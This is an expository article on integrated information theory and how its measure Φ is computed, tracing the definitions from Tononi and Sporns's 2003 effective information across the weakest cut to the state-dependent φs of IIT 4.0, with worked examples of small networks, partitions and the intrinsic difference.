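# Measuring integrated information and choosing the units of a causal analysis

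## What it means to measure integration, and the terms needed

Integrated information, usually written Φ (the Greek capital phi), measures how far the parts of a system act on one another as a single whole. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns defined the first version in 2003. A year later Tononi based a theory of consciousness on it, called integrated information theory (IIT). In principle, one can compute Φ for any system described as a set of interacting components, such as neurons, logic gates or genes. The definition has changed several times since 2003 and is still not settled. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi's *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* altered the formula again in April 2026.

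### Many states, no integration

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, argued for such a measure by comparing a person with two devices. One is a photodiode, a simple light sensor. When it faces a blank screen that switches on and off, it can distinguish light from dark, as a person can. But it has only two possible states, so entering one rules out only the other, which amounts to one bit of information. A person who sees the screen light up rules out darkness and also every frame of every possible film, since each frame would have put the person in a different state. In Tononi's view, this much larger number of possible states is part of what separates the person from the photodiode.

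Variety can't be all that consciousness requires, because a digital camera has it too. The sensor chip of an idealised one-megapixel camera is a million photodiodes. If each has two states, the chip has 2^1,000,000 states, or a million bits, and it would enter a different state for every frame of every film. Few people think that a camera is conscious. The photodiodes don't influence one another, so cutting the chip into a million separate photodiodes would not change the camera's performance. But disconnecting the parts of a brain that support consciousness has disastrous effects. Tononi's example is split-brain surgery, which separates the two hemispheres and, in his reading, leaves two subjects of experience, each with a smaller range of states.

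The comparison with a person relies on intuitions about experience, but the point about the chip does not. "Integration" here means that cutting a system into parts changes what it does. This depends on the system's wiring and can be tested, and it is separate from how many states the system has. If an engineer wired the million photodiodes so that they always switched together, the chip would be thoroughly connected but would have only two states, the same as one photodiode. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) found that, among small simulated networks, strictly modular ones lack integration and homogeneous ones lack information. A measure of integrated information should be low for both.

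### Two units that copy each other

A *unit*, or element, is a component with two or more possible states that one can set from outside and observe. Take two units, A and B, each either off (0) or on (1). The *state* of the pair is the two values together, so 10 means that A is on and B is off. Time passes in discrete steps. At each step, or *update*, A takes the value that B had, and B takes the value that A had. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, list the complete behaviour of this pair, which one can write out as a table of probabilities:

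| Present state (AB) | Next: 00 | Next: 10 | Next: 01 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a *transition probability matrix* (TPM), which gives the probability of each next state for each state that one puts the system into. Every entry here is 0 or 1 because the units copy without error. Real components are noisier. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-unit example in which "both off" leads back to itself with probability 0.81 and to "only A on" with probability 0.09. These probabilities follow if each unit independently has a 0.9 chance of being off next, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of both being on is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) assumes that chance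 acts on each unit independently once the present state is fixed, so any coordination between A and B at the next step has to come from the present state.

The size of a TPM grows exponentially with the number of units, as do the number of subsets of units and the number of ways to divide them up. Ten binary units have 1,024 states, so their TPM has more than a million entries. Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that this is why the typical network in the IIT literature has three to six binary units. Researchers use these small networks, which are not meant to be realistic brains, because they can compute every quantity exactly and check whether the definition gives a sensible answer.

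To fill in a TPM, one has to *set* the system to each state and see what follows, because watching it run isn't enough to identify the rule. If the copying pair starts in 10 and is left alone, it alternates between 10 and 01 forever. That record fits the true rule, in which each unit copies the other, but also a false one, in which each unit flips its own value and the units aren't connected. Setting the pair to 00 distinguishes the two rules, because copying keeps it at 00 and flipping would send it to 11.

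Observation alone can also suggest connections that aren't there. If the camera faces a blank screen that flickers at random, all its photodiodes go on and off together, but covering one doesn't affect the others. IIT therefore uses interventions throughout and includes states that the system would never reach by itself. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) stress that this approach assumes all states are equally likely beforehand.

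To *noise* the connection from A to B is to feed B the result of a fair coin toss instead of A's value. Suppose the pair is in state 10 again. With the connection intact, the next state is certain to be 01. With it noised, A still turns off, because B was off, but B is equally likely to be on or off, so the next state is 00 or 01 with equal probability. The difference between these two predictions is what the connection contributed. The replacement input is random because a constant 0 would itself influence B, by always turning it off.

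In larger networks, random input does not always produce an evenly random output. An OR gate, which turns on if at least one of its inputs is on, is on three-quarters of the time when both inputs are coin tosses. If A sends its output to several units, each of them needs its own coin toss. With one shared toss, two units that copy A would always agree, so the noise itself would create a correlation.

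A *partition* divides the units into parts and replaces the connections between the parts with noise. Two units, A and B, can be partitioned in only one way, but four units can be split into two parts in seven ways. Balduzzi and Tononi consider two copying pairs, A with B and C with D, with no connection between the pairs. By their 2008 measure, the four units together generate 4 bits and each pair alone generates 2. Separating AB from CD loses nothing, while separating AC from BD cuts every connection and loses all 4 bits. Only the first of these partitions shows that the four units are two separate systems. Researchers therefore look for the *minimum partition*, the one that makes the least difference to the system after a correction for the size of the parts. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, describe this search for the "weakest link" as common to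 all the measures they compare, though the measures differ in how they score the loss.

Most systems also have surroundings. Suppose B is an AND gate, which turns on only if both its inputs are on, and its inputs are A and a third unit, C, outside the pair. B then copies A when C is on and stays off when C is off, whatever A does. The influence of A on B therefore depends on the state of C, which is called a *background unit*. Balduzzi and Tononi averaged over all possible states of the outside units, whereas Albantakis and colleagues use the actual state of those units in the 2023 version.

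### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Scoring a loss takes three quantities from information theory, all measured in bits.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about an outcome before one knows it. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948, and *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) gives the standard formula, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

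*Mutual information* is the uncertainty that two variables share: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is their joint entropy. In the copying pair, if a fair coin toss sets A and B is read one step later, each has an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is also 1 bit, because A determines B, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If B copied A correctly only nine times in ten, it would be 0.53 bits, and if the connection were noised, it would be 0. Because the experimenter's coin set A, the shared information can only reflect an effect of A on B. Mutual information computed from passively recorded data may not reflect an effect of one variable on the other. For example, any two of the photodiodes in front of the flickering screen would share 1 bit, even though neither affects the other.

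*Divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence and also called relative entropy, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes: D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The divergence of the loaded coin from the fair one is 0.53 bits, but the divergence of the fair coin from the loaded one is 0.74 bits, so divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution of two variables from what it would be if they were independent, as *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) sets out.

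Divergence can be calculated for a single state, whereas mutual information is an average over many. Balduzzi and Tononi use the example of a network of three AND gates. Before the current state is known, all eight possible previous states are equally likely. If the current state is 001, the previous state must have been 110, and the divergence of that certainty from the uniform distribution over eight states is 3 bits. If the current state is 000, four previous states are possible, and the divergence is only 1 bit. The same network therefore yields different amounts of information in different states.

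### The theory of consciousness behind the measure

IIT starts with six properties that Tononi and his colleagues take to be true of every conceivable experience, which they call axioms. An experience exists; it exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality); it is this specific one (information); it is a unified whole (integration); it has definite borders (exclusion); and it has a structure of parts and relations (composition). They then translate each axiom into a requirement, or postulate, on the *substrate* of consciousness, the set of physical units that supports it. The units must be able to affect and be affected, and they must do so among themselves. In their present state, they must specify a particular cause and effect, and they must do this as a whole that any partition would disrupt. The substrate must also be one definite set of units, and its subsets must have causes and effects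 of their own. According to the theory, a system is conscious if and only if it meets all six requirements.

The step from axioms to postulates is the weak point in IIT's argument. Albantakis and colleagues call it an inference to a good explanation, so it is not a proof, and someone could accept all six axioms and still translate them into different postulates. The axioms are also not equally secure. Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to much of the theory, remark that exclusion is not obvious from introspection, though they think it a reasonable assumption. This matters here because IIT derives its rule for choosing units from exclusion.

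One can study the measure without accepting any of this. Balduzzi and Tononi suggested in 2008 that it might be useful for describing computational systems whether or not it bears on consciousness, and others have used it that way. Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity*, treat it as a gauge of complexity. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011) tracks it in simulated creatures as they evolve. Hanson and Walker discuss a 2017 analysis in which William Marshall and others identified three integrated groups, of eight, six and three components, in a model of the yeast cell cycle.

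Tononi's group justifies many details of the formula by appeal to the theory's axioms, so anyone who sets the theory aside needs another reason to prefer one formula over another.

Whether or not one accepts the claim about consciousness, one still has to decide how to compute the number from a TPM and a partition, and which units to compute it over. In the copying pair, the units A and B were given. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a brain the units might be synapses, single neurons or groups of neurons, and the state that counts might last a millisecond, a tenth of a second or a whole second.

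## The 2003 measure: effective information across the weakest cut

Tononi and Sporns (2003), in *Measuring information integration*, defined Φ as the smallest amount of effective information that two complementary parts of a set of units can exchange. Φ developed from neural complexity, a measure they had proposed in 1994 with the biologist Gerald Edelman. To compute neural complexity, one finds the mutual information between a part of the system and everything else while the system runs undisturbed, then averages the result over all parts of the same size. One then adds up these averages for parts of one unit, two units and so on, up to half the system. The total is high if the parts have many states and those states are related to what the rest of the system is doing.

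Neural complexity can be high even when a system consists of independent parts, because it averages over ways of splitting the system. Suppose one fair coin decides whether lamps A and B are both on or both off, and a second coin does the same for lamps C and D. Each lamp shares 1 bit with the other three. The four lamps split into two pairs in three ways, which share 0, 2 and 2 bits, or 1.33 on average. Neural complexity adds the averages for single lamps and pairs, giving 2.33 bits, although AB and CD are independent. Tononi and Sporns replaced the averages with the minimum across all splits, which is 0 here. They also measured the effects of interventions instead of observed correlations. Intervening on the lamps would show that A and B have no effect on each other, even though they always match.

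### The procedure

Take a set of units and divide it into two parts, P and Q. Replace everything that P sends out with independent random noise at maximum entropy, so that for binary units every pattern of outputs is equally likely. Then measure how much of the variety in Q's responses comes from P. This is the *effective information* from P to Q:

EI(P→Q) = I(P′; Q)

P′ is P with its outputs randomised, and I is mutual information. As with the coin toss in the copying pair, any information P′ and Q share must come from an effect of P on Q. *Measuring information integration* makes explicit that P can also act on Q indirectly, through units outside the set.

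The quantity is high when different outputs from P produce different responses in Q. It is low if the connections are weak, and also if they are strong but every output has the same result. It can't exceed the maximum entropy of P or of Q, whichever is smaller. The effect of Q on P is usually different, so one repeats the procedure in the other direction and adds the two results to get EI(P↔Q), the effective information across the cut. (A measure from 2013 has nearly the same name, but it concerns a whole system's effect on its own next state and involves no cut.)

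The copying pair has only one cut. EI(A→B) is 1 bit, the information B shares with A's coin toss. EI(B→A) is also 1 bit, so the total across the cut is 2 bits.

Now take two such pairs, A with B and C with D, and treat all four units as one set. There are seven cuts:

| Cut | Effective information, both directions (bits) | Maximum entropy of the smaller part (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB from CD | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 | 0 |
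| One unit from the other three (four such cuts) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| AC from BD | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AD from BC | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 2 |

The cut with the lowest ratio is the *minimum information bipartition*, the 2003 version of the minimum partition. Φ is the effective information across it. Φ is 0 for the four units together, because cutting between the pairs changes nothing, and 2 bits for each pair on its own.

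### Why the ratio only chooses the cut

The effective information between a single binary unit and the rest of a system is at most 2 bits, one in each direction. Between two groups of four such units, it can reach 8 bits. A search for the cut with the lowest raw value would therefore tend to separate single units, however the system was wired. Suppose eight units form two loosely linked groups of four. Any single unit exchanges the full 2 bits with the other seven, and the groups exchange 3 bits with each other. The cut around a single unit has the lower raw value, although 2 bits is the most a single unit can exchange and 3 bits is far below the groups' maximum. Dividing each value by the number of units on the smaller side of the cut corrects for this. The result is 2 ÷ 1 = 2 for a single unit and 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 for the groups, so the weakest cut is the one between the groups.

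The ratio would make a poor final measure, though, because its maximum is 2 whatever the size of the system, and two units that copy each other already reach it. Φ is meant to be an amount, so Tononi and Sporns used the ratio only to find the cut. They then defined Φ as the unnormalized effective information across that cut, which is 3 bits in this example.

Under this two-step rule, a small change in wiring can sharply change Φ. Suppose one unit in the same network exchanged only 0.8 bits with the rest. Its ratio would be 0.8, just above 0.75, and Φ would still be 3 bits. If slightly weaker connections reduced the exchange to 0.7 bits, the unit's cut would become the minimum and Φ would fall to 0.7 bits. Dividing by the maximum entropy of the smaller part also favours even splits, because that entropy is greatest when the parts are equal. Tononi noted in 2004 that, other things being equal,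 the minimum cut usually divides a system in half.

### Complexes, and how they overlap

To find which sets of units in a larger system count as integrated, one computes Φ for every subset of two or more units, ranks the subsets, and discards any that lies inside a larger one with a higher Φ. The remaining subsets with Φ above zero are the *complexes*. The system of two copying pairs has eleven subsets to test. AB and CD score 2 bits each and the other nine score 0, so AB and CD are the two complexes.

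If the same four units are wired in a ring instead, so that B copies A, C copies B, D copies C and A copies D, each unit still copies exactly one other. Over one update, the effective information is 2 bits across a cut that separates one unit from the rest (a ratio of 2), and also 2 bits across a cut that splits the ring into two pairs of neighbours (a ratio of 1). The second cut is the minimum because its ratio is lower, so Φ for the ring is 2 bits. Two neighbours taken alone have a Φ of only 1 bit, because the copying between them runs one way, and any three units also have a Φ of 1 bit. All of these subsets lie inside the ring, which has a higher Φ, so the ring is a single complex of four units.

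A third arrangement gives an odder result, in which unit B belongs to three complexes. A and B copy each other, and C copies B without sending anything back. The pair AB has a Φ of 2 bits. All three units together have a Φ of 1 bit, since the weakest cut, between AB and C, carries influence in only one direction. The rule removes a subset only if a *larger* set containing it has a higher Φ, so AB and ABC are both complexes. BC, with 1 bit, is also a complex because the Φ of ABC is equal, not higher.

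Tononi accepted this overlap. In the 2004 paper he called the complex with the highest Φ the *main complex*, and a unit through which a complex acts on the outside, as B does here on C, a *port-out*. The example also shows that the 2003 measure doesn't require influence to return to its source. Tononi calculated Φ for two four-unit networks in which it never returns. In one, unit 1 connects to the other three, and in the other the units form a chain. Each network is a single complex with a Φ of 10 bits.

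### Units with graded activity

Four binary units could not yield ten bits, but Tononi and Sporns did most of their calculations with graded units, whose activity can take any value. Each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs plus its own noise. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve, so the activity of the whole network is Gaussian too.

This makes the calculation much easier, because one needs only the *covariance matrix*, a table with the variance of each unit's activity on the diagonal and, elsewhere, how far each pair of units varies together. One can derive it from the connection strengths without running the network. The entropy of n Gaussian units is

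H(X) = ½ log₂((2πe)ⁿ |COV(X)|)

where |COV(X)| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. When one puts this into the formula for mutual information, the constants cancel:

I(P;Q) = ½ log₂(|COV(P)| · |COV(Q)| ÷ |COV(PQ)|)

In a system of two units, A and B, we replace A's output with Gaussian noise of variance 1. B receives half of A's value plus its own noise, of variance 0.01. The variance of B is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, and its covariance with A is 0.5. The determinant of their covariance matrix is 1 × 0.26 − 0.5² = 0.01, so the effective information from A to B is ½ log₂(0.26 ÷ 0.01), about 2.35 bits. If B acts on A in the same way, the two directions add up to a Φ of about 4.7 bits.

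Reducing the variance of the units' own noise to 0.0001, with the wiring unchanged, raises Φ to 11.3 bits. Each time this variance is divided by four, the effective information grows by about one bit in each direction, without limit. The Φ of a graded model therefore depends on the noise level the modeller chose as well as the wiring. Such values can be compared between networks with the same settings, but not with the 2 bits of the copying pair. The modeller also has to choose the strength of the injected noise, because a graded variable has no maximum entropy until its variance is fixed.

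### What the simulations found

For a network of eight units, Tononi and Sporns searched every subset and every way of cutting it in two. This search covers 247 subsets and 3,025 cuts, and each cut needs a calculation in both directions. The number of cuts roughly triples with each added unit, and a network of sixteen units has more than 21 million.

*Measuring information integration* then examines which wiring gives the highest Φ when the total connection strength is fixed. One series of networks runs from complete separation to complete uniformity. In each network, connection strength falls off with the distance between units along a bell curve, and the width of the curve varies across the series. When the curve is very narrow (0.001), each unit is in effect connected only to itself and Φ is zero. At widths from about 0.01 to 0.1, Φ rises to a maximum. At a width of 1, every unit affects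 every other equally and Φ is low again.

Separate units score zero because they have no effect on each other. Uniformly connected units score badly because every unit receives the same sum of inputs. If four units send out a random pattern, the four on the other side of the cut all respond to its total, so patterns with the same total have the same effect. Although there are many connections, the signals they carry are mostly redundant.

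When Tononi and Sporns let a computer adjust the connections to raise Φ, the result depended on how noisy the units were. In a nearly noiseless network, where each unit's own noise was 0.00001 and the injected noise was 1, every unit had a different arrangement of inputs and outputs. At a noise level of 0.1, the best network was sparse. That makes sense, because a few strong connections stand out from noise better than many weak ones. In a third search, reported in *Measuring information integration*, the connections had equal strength and the computer could only move them around. In the resulting network, each unit had two inputs and two outputs, and few pairs of units were connected in both directions.

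In Tononi's 2004 paper, an optimised eight-unit network had a Φ of 74 bits. Spreading the same amount of connectivity evenly gave 20 bits, and arranging it into four independent modules gave four complexes of 20 bits each.

### Φ as a quantity of consciousness

The 2003 paper presented a way of analysing networks. In 2004 Tononi made the much larger claim that the Φ of a complex is the quantity of consciousness it has, and that complexes are the subjects of experience. His paper that year compared simple models with facts about the brain.

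The thalamocortical system (the cerebral cortex and the thalamus beneath it) has specialised regions with dense connections between them. Widespread damage to it abolishes consciousness. The cerebellum contains more neurons than the cortex, yet people can lose it with little direct effect on their consciousness. Tononi attributed this to wiring, since patches of the cerebellum work largely independently of one another. A model of three eight-unit modules, with strong connections within each module and little interaction between them, had three separate complexes of 20 bits each. Adding more such modules would add complexes without making any of them larger.

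Similar models represented the pathways into and out of the cortex. Adding several separate input lines to a main complex did not change which elements belonged to it and barely changed its Φ. The lines and the main complex together formed a larger complex with a very low Φ. Tononi used this to explain why someone who goes blind in adulthood through damage to the retina still sees in dreams.

One model represents split-brain surgery. Two groups of eight units stand for the hemispheres and have two-way connections between them, and a single "subcortical" unit sends signals to both. The sixteen hemisphere units form a main complex of 72 bits. Cutting the connections between the groups leaves two complexes of 61 bits each. Tononi interpreted this as two subjects, each with somewhat less consciousness than the original. The two values sum to 122 bits, more than the 72 bits before the cut, but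 the theory does not require adding the values of different complexes.

The subcortical unit also produces the overlap described above. With it included, the seventeen units form a complex with a Φ of 10 bits, whether or not the hemispheres are connected. Before the operation, every unit in the hemispheres therefore belongs to both a 72-bit complex and a 10-bit complex. If complexes are subjects of experience, the model contains two subjects, one inside the other. Tononi described the seventeen-unit complex as a sense in which the hemispheres still form an integrated entity after the operation. Later versions of the theory do not allow such overlaps.

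These results are good evidence that the measure behaves as intended, but weaker evidence about brains, because Tononi chose wiring to imitate the cortex, the cerebellum or a split brain, and nobody had measured Φ in any of the three. A different theory in which consciousness depends on widespread communication in the cortex could explain the same clinical facts.

### The objections of 2006

Seth, Izhikevich and colleagues (2006), in *Theories and measures of consciousness*, examined Φ alongside neural complexity and their own measure, causal density, which is the fraction of possible connections along which one unit's past helps predict another's future. Edelman, a co-author, had helped to devise neural complexity. The group concluded that no single measure captures the complexity of the systems that support consciousness, and that all three have practical limitations.

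One of their criticisms of Φ is that the formula for effective information doesn't specify when to read Q. If one reads Q at the moment the noise goes into P, the noise has had no time to act, and Φ is 0 for every system that evolves in discrete steps. This is easy to fix by reading Q one update later, as in the calculations above.

Their main example, which is harder to deal with, is a network of n units in which the outputs of units 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 2, 4 and 8, and so on. Every unit receives the same weighted sum and outputs +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. The last unit's weight is greater than all the others put together, so its output determines the sign of the sum. If undisturbed, the network settles within two steps into one of two uniform states.

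Seth and colleagues proved that the Φ of this network is n bits. Because the weights are powers of two, each pattern of outputs from one part produces a different sum in the other, so the sums determine the entire pattern. With 100 units, Φ is 100 bits, even though the network always ends up in one of two states.

They then described the same network by each unit's output, +1 or −1, instead of the sum inside it. The outputs follow the same course as before. But all the units on one side of a cut now share a single signal that can carry at most 1 bit in each direction, so Φ can't exceed 2 bits however large the network is. The extra bits in the first description are real differences inside the units, but they don't reach other units, since each unit passes on only the sign of its sum.

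In a second example, two oscillators are linked so strongly that they always keep in step. If one divides the cycle into two phases, each oscillator conveys 1 bit to the other and Φ is 2 bits. With 1,024 phases, Φ is 20 bits, and with continuous phase it is infinite. Noise in a real oscillator would keep Φ finite, but its value would then depend on the amount of noise, as it did for the two graded units.

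Switching to a version of entropy made for continuous variables does not solve the problem of the infinity, because its value changes with the unit of measurement. For an oscillator with a period of half a second, it is −1 bit with time in seconds and about 9 bits with time in milliseconds. The search for the weakest cut divides by a maximum entropy, so the ratio is meaningless when that entropy is negative or zero.

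Causal density and neural complexity also depend on the choice of variables, as Seth and colleagues acknowledged. This is a tolerable defect in a statistic used for a particular purpose. It matters far more for Φ, because Tononi held that Φ is the amount of experience in a network, a fundamental quantity like mass or charge, and that amount presumably doesn't change when someone writes the network's equations differently. Tononi's rule for choosing variables was to use the scale at which Φ is greatest, but the oscillators have no such scale, since a finer division always gives a higher Φ.

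The remaining objection is that the 2003 version of Φ measures a capacity, while consciousness looks more like a process that changes from moment to moment. This version depends on how the parts would respond to every possible perturbation, regardless of the system's actual state. George Reeke, another co-author, argued in Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number* that scientists should look at development and learning, "not just static network properties".

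Tononi had defended the use of a capacity two years earlier. He argued that someone who woke from a coma for a single second would be conscious for that second, without having to pass through all the other available states, because those states only need to be possible. He compared this to mass, which is a disposition to resist acceleration and has actual effects. He accepted that a brain in which no neuron was firing would be conscious if every neuron was ready to respond, and that a brain made to replay your neural activity exactly, with its synapses blocked, would not be.

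The capacity can also change while the anatomy stays the same. In a detailed model of the cortex in deep sleep, any perturbation sent the whole network into the same all-on or all-off response. Fewer distinct responses mean a lower Φ, so Φ can differ between waking and dreamless sleep. It doesn't change from one waking moment to the next as long as the neurons stay equally ready to respond, so a silent brain and a busy one get the same value. Balduzzi and Tononi dropped this feature in 2008, when they introduced a measure whose value depends on the network's current state.

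## Measures for a system in a particular state, from 2008 to 2026

### 2008: what the present state implies about the past

To calculate the 2008 measure, which Balduzzi and Tononi wrote with a small φ, one takes the network's present state and works out what could have preceded it. One first treats all previous states as equally likely. One then sets the system to each of them in turn, records how often the present state follows, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each previous state given the present one. The divergence of this distribution from the initial equal probabilities is the information the system generates by being in its present state, as in the earlier example of the three AND gates.

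This information may or may not be integrated. To find out, Balduzzi and Tononi repeat the procedure for each part of a partition, replacing everything outside the part with noise, and multiply the parts' distributions together. Integrated information is the divergence of the whole's distribution from this product, at the minimum partition:

φ = D(whole's distribution over past states ‖ product of the parts' distributions)

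When the copying pair is in state 10, its previous state must have been 01. Taken alone, A receives noise as input, so its present state gives no information about its previous state, and the same is true of B. The product of their distributions therefore gives each of the four possible previous states a probability of 1/4. The distribution for the whole pair gives 01 a probability of 1, so its divergence from the product is log₂ 4, and φ is 2 bits.

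The value now changes with the network's activity. Balduzzi and Tononi simulated four networks whose units fire when they receive at least two spikes, and averaged φ over all states with the same number of active units. The average was highest when some units were firing and others were silent. It was zero when every unit fired, because the parts accounted for everything the whole implied about the past. Silent networks had a small positive φ, because staying silent also rules out some previous states.

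The 2008 measure covers only the past, so φ can be positive even when influence runs one way. In another example, Balduzzi and Tononi add three units, each of which copies one of the three AND gates. The gates form a main complex with a φ of 3 bits. All six units together have a φ of 0, because the copies add nothing to what the gates imply about the past. But one gate and its copy have a φ of 1 bit, even though the copy has no effect on the gate. The pair is therefore also a complex, and it shares a gate with the main complex.

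### 2014: causes, effects and a ban on overlap

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, presented IIT 3.0, which requires a unit to have both causes and effects within the system. If a unit receives signals from the system but sends none back, an outside observer could use its state to learn about the system's past, but nothing in the system depends on that state. If a unit sends signals to the system but receives none, its own state doesn't depend on the system. Oizumi and colleagues therefore calculate the cause side and the effect side separately and keep the smaller value, which is zero for both kinds of unit. They compare the receiving unit to an employee who transcribes recordings of a company's board meetings but isn't part of the board, because he has no way to give it feedback.

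A cut in IIT 3.0 replaces the signals from one group of units to the rest with noise and leaves the return connections intact. If any group has no influence on the rest, cutting its outputs changes nothing, and the whole system scores zero. The two four-unit networks that Tononi scored at 10 bits in 2004 would score zero under this rule, because influence in them never returns to its source.

In IIT 3.0, Oizumi and colleagues also found, for each subset of a system's units, the cause and the effect that are hardest to reduce to separate parts. They called the result a *concept*, and redefined Φ as the difference that the least damaging cut makes to the whole collection of concepts. Their running example has an OR gate, an AND gate and an XOR gate, which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Six of the seven subsets specify a concept, and the least damaging cut, which severs the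 connections from the OR and AND gates to the XOR gate, destroys four of the six.

The *earth mover's distance* replaced divergence as the measure of difference between distributions. It measures how much probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and how far, where the distance between two states is the number of units that differ. Moving all the probability from 00 to 11 gives a distance of 2, and moving it from 00 to 01 gives a distance of 1.

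The most far-reaching change was to make complexes exclusive. A *complex* in IIT 3.0 is a set of units with a higher Φ than any set that overlaps it, so each unit belongs to at most one complex at a time. In the earlier example, where A and B copy each other and C copies B, the 2003 rule gave three complexes, AB, BC and ABC. Under the new rule, only AB is a complex, and complexes could not overlap even if C sent signals back. One of Oizumi and colleagues' networks contains a set of five units with positive Φ, but three of the five have a higher Φ on their own, so the set of five is not a complex. Those three form the main complex, and the other two form a minor complex.

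Oizumi and colleagues called the earth mover's distance their current measure of choice. The theory's postulates did not dictate it, so another measure might have replaced it and changed every value. Φ could also be ambiguous, because two causes of a subset can tie as the hardest to reduce. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) describes the versions of the theory as differing mainly in the measure of difference and the cut system used for comparison, both of which IIT 4.0 changed.

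### A measure derived from requirements

Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *A measure for intrinsic information*, set out to derive a measure of difference from stated requirements. They imagine a person sealed in a room with a screen that displays symbols from outside. In one room, a single reliable wire feeds the screen, which can show two symbols. In another, eight wires feed the screen, so it can show 256 symbols, but seven carry pure noise. By the usual measures both channels carry 1 bit, because an engineer with access to both ends could extract the good wire's signal. The person in the room can't separate signal from noise, so the second room is much worse for them, with the correct symbol on the screen only once in 128 times.

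Barbosa and colleagues compare P, the distribution over symbols given what the screen shows, with Q, the distribution expected by chance. They require three things of the measure:

- **Causality.** It is zero if and only if P and Q are the same.
- **Specificity.** It depends on one symbol, the one that gives the highest value, rather than on an average over all of them.
- **Intrinsicality.** When one noiseless channel extends another, their values add up. When a channel of pure noise with m symbols extends a channel, the value is divided by m.

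They proved that only one formula, up to a constant multiplier, meets all three. They call it the *intrinsic difference*:

ID(P,Q) = max p log₂(p/q)

The maximum is over all possible outcomes. The factor p in front of the logarithm is the *selectivity*, which measures how concentrated probability is on that outcome. The logarithm is the *informativeness*, which measures how far the outcome's probability exceeds chance. Because the result is a weighted value for a single outcome, its unit is called the *ibit* (intrinsic bit) instead of the bit.

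The reliable wire scores 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 ibit. The channel with seven noisy wires scores 1/128 × log₂(1/128 ÷ 1/256), or about 0.008 ibits. Intrinsic difference can also be larger than divergence. The coin that lands heads nine times in ten diverges from a fair one by 0.53 bits, but its intrinsic difference is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 = 0.76 ibits, because intrinsic difference omits the negative term for tails.

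The proof shows that the formula follows from the requirements, so any objection to the formula must be an objection to a requirement. Few people would dispute the causality requirement. The noise requirement is more debatable because it fixes the exact rate at which noise reduces the value. Someone who thought noise should reduce the value at a different rate would need a different formula.

### Calculating φs

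In *System Integrated Information* (2022), Marshall, Grasso and colleagues used the intrinsic difference to define φs, the integrated information of a system in its present state. Albantakis and colleagues made φs part of IIT 4.0 in 2023. The calculation has four steps.

The calculation starts with the system's TPM, with the background units held in their actual present states. This is enough for finding effects, but finding causes requires inferring the background units' previous states from the present state of all units.

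The next step is to find which effect the present state *specifies*. For each possible next state e, one calculates

ii_e = p(e|s) log₂( p(e|s) ÷ p(e) )

where s is the present state, p(e|s) is the probability that e follows it, and p(e) is the average probability of e over all the states to which one could set the system. The specified effect is the state with the highest value. The formula for causes is similar:

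ii_c = p(c|s) log₂( p(s|c) ÷ p(s) )

Here p(c|s), calculated with Bayes' rule, is the probability that c came before the present state s, and p(s|c) is the probability that c leads to s. These values are the system's *intrinsic information*.

Both noise and redundancy lower intrinsic information. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, four units that work without error, each with its own rule, have 4 ibits of intrinsic information for both cause and effect. If one unit follows its rule only 60% of the time, both values fall to 1.95. If instead that unit duplicates another's rule, two previous states could have led to the present one. The cause value falls to 1.5 and the effect value to 3, although nothing in the system is random.

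The third step is to cut the system. A *directed partition* divides it into two or more parts and, for each part, noises its inputs, its outputs or both. For a partition θ, one compares the intact and the cut probability of the same specified states:

φe = p(e|s) log₂( p(e|s) ÷ pθ(e|s) )

φc = p(c|s) log₂( p(s|c) ÷ pθ(s|c) )

If the cut makes the state more likely, the value counts as zero. The smaller of φe and φc is the integrated information across that partition. The cause formula has a backward probability in front of the logarithm and forward probabilities inside it. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that their cause formula is not strictly an intrinsic difference between two distributions, so Barbosa and colleagues' proof supports it only by analogy.

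Finally, one finds the minimum partition, again correcting for size. Marshall and colleagues proved that a partition's largest possible value equals the number of connections it could cut, counting every pair of units across the cut, whether or not they are connected. Noising one binary input can at most halve the probability of a unit's next state, and each halving counts as 1 ibit. One therefore divides each partition's value by this number, picks the partition with the lowest result, and reports that partition's original value as φs.

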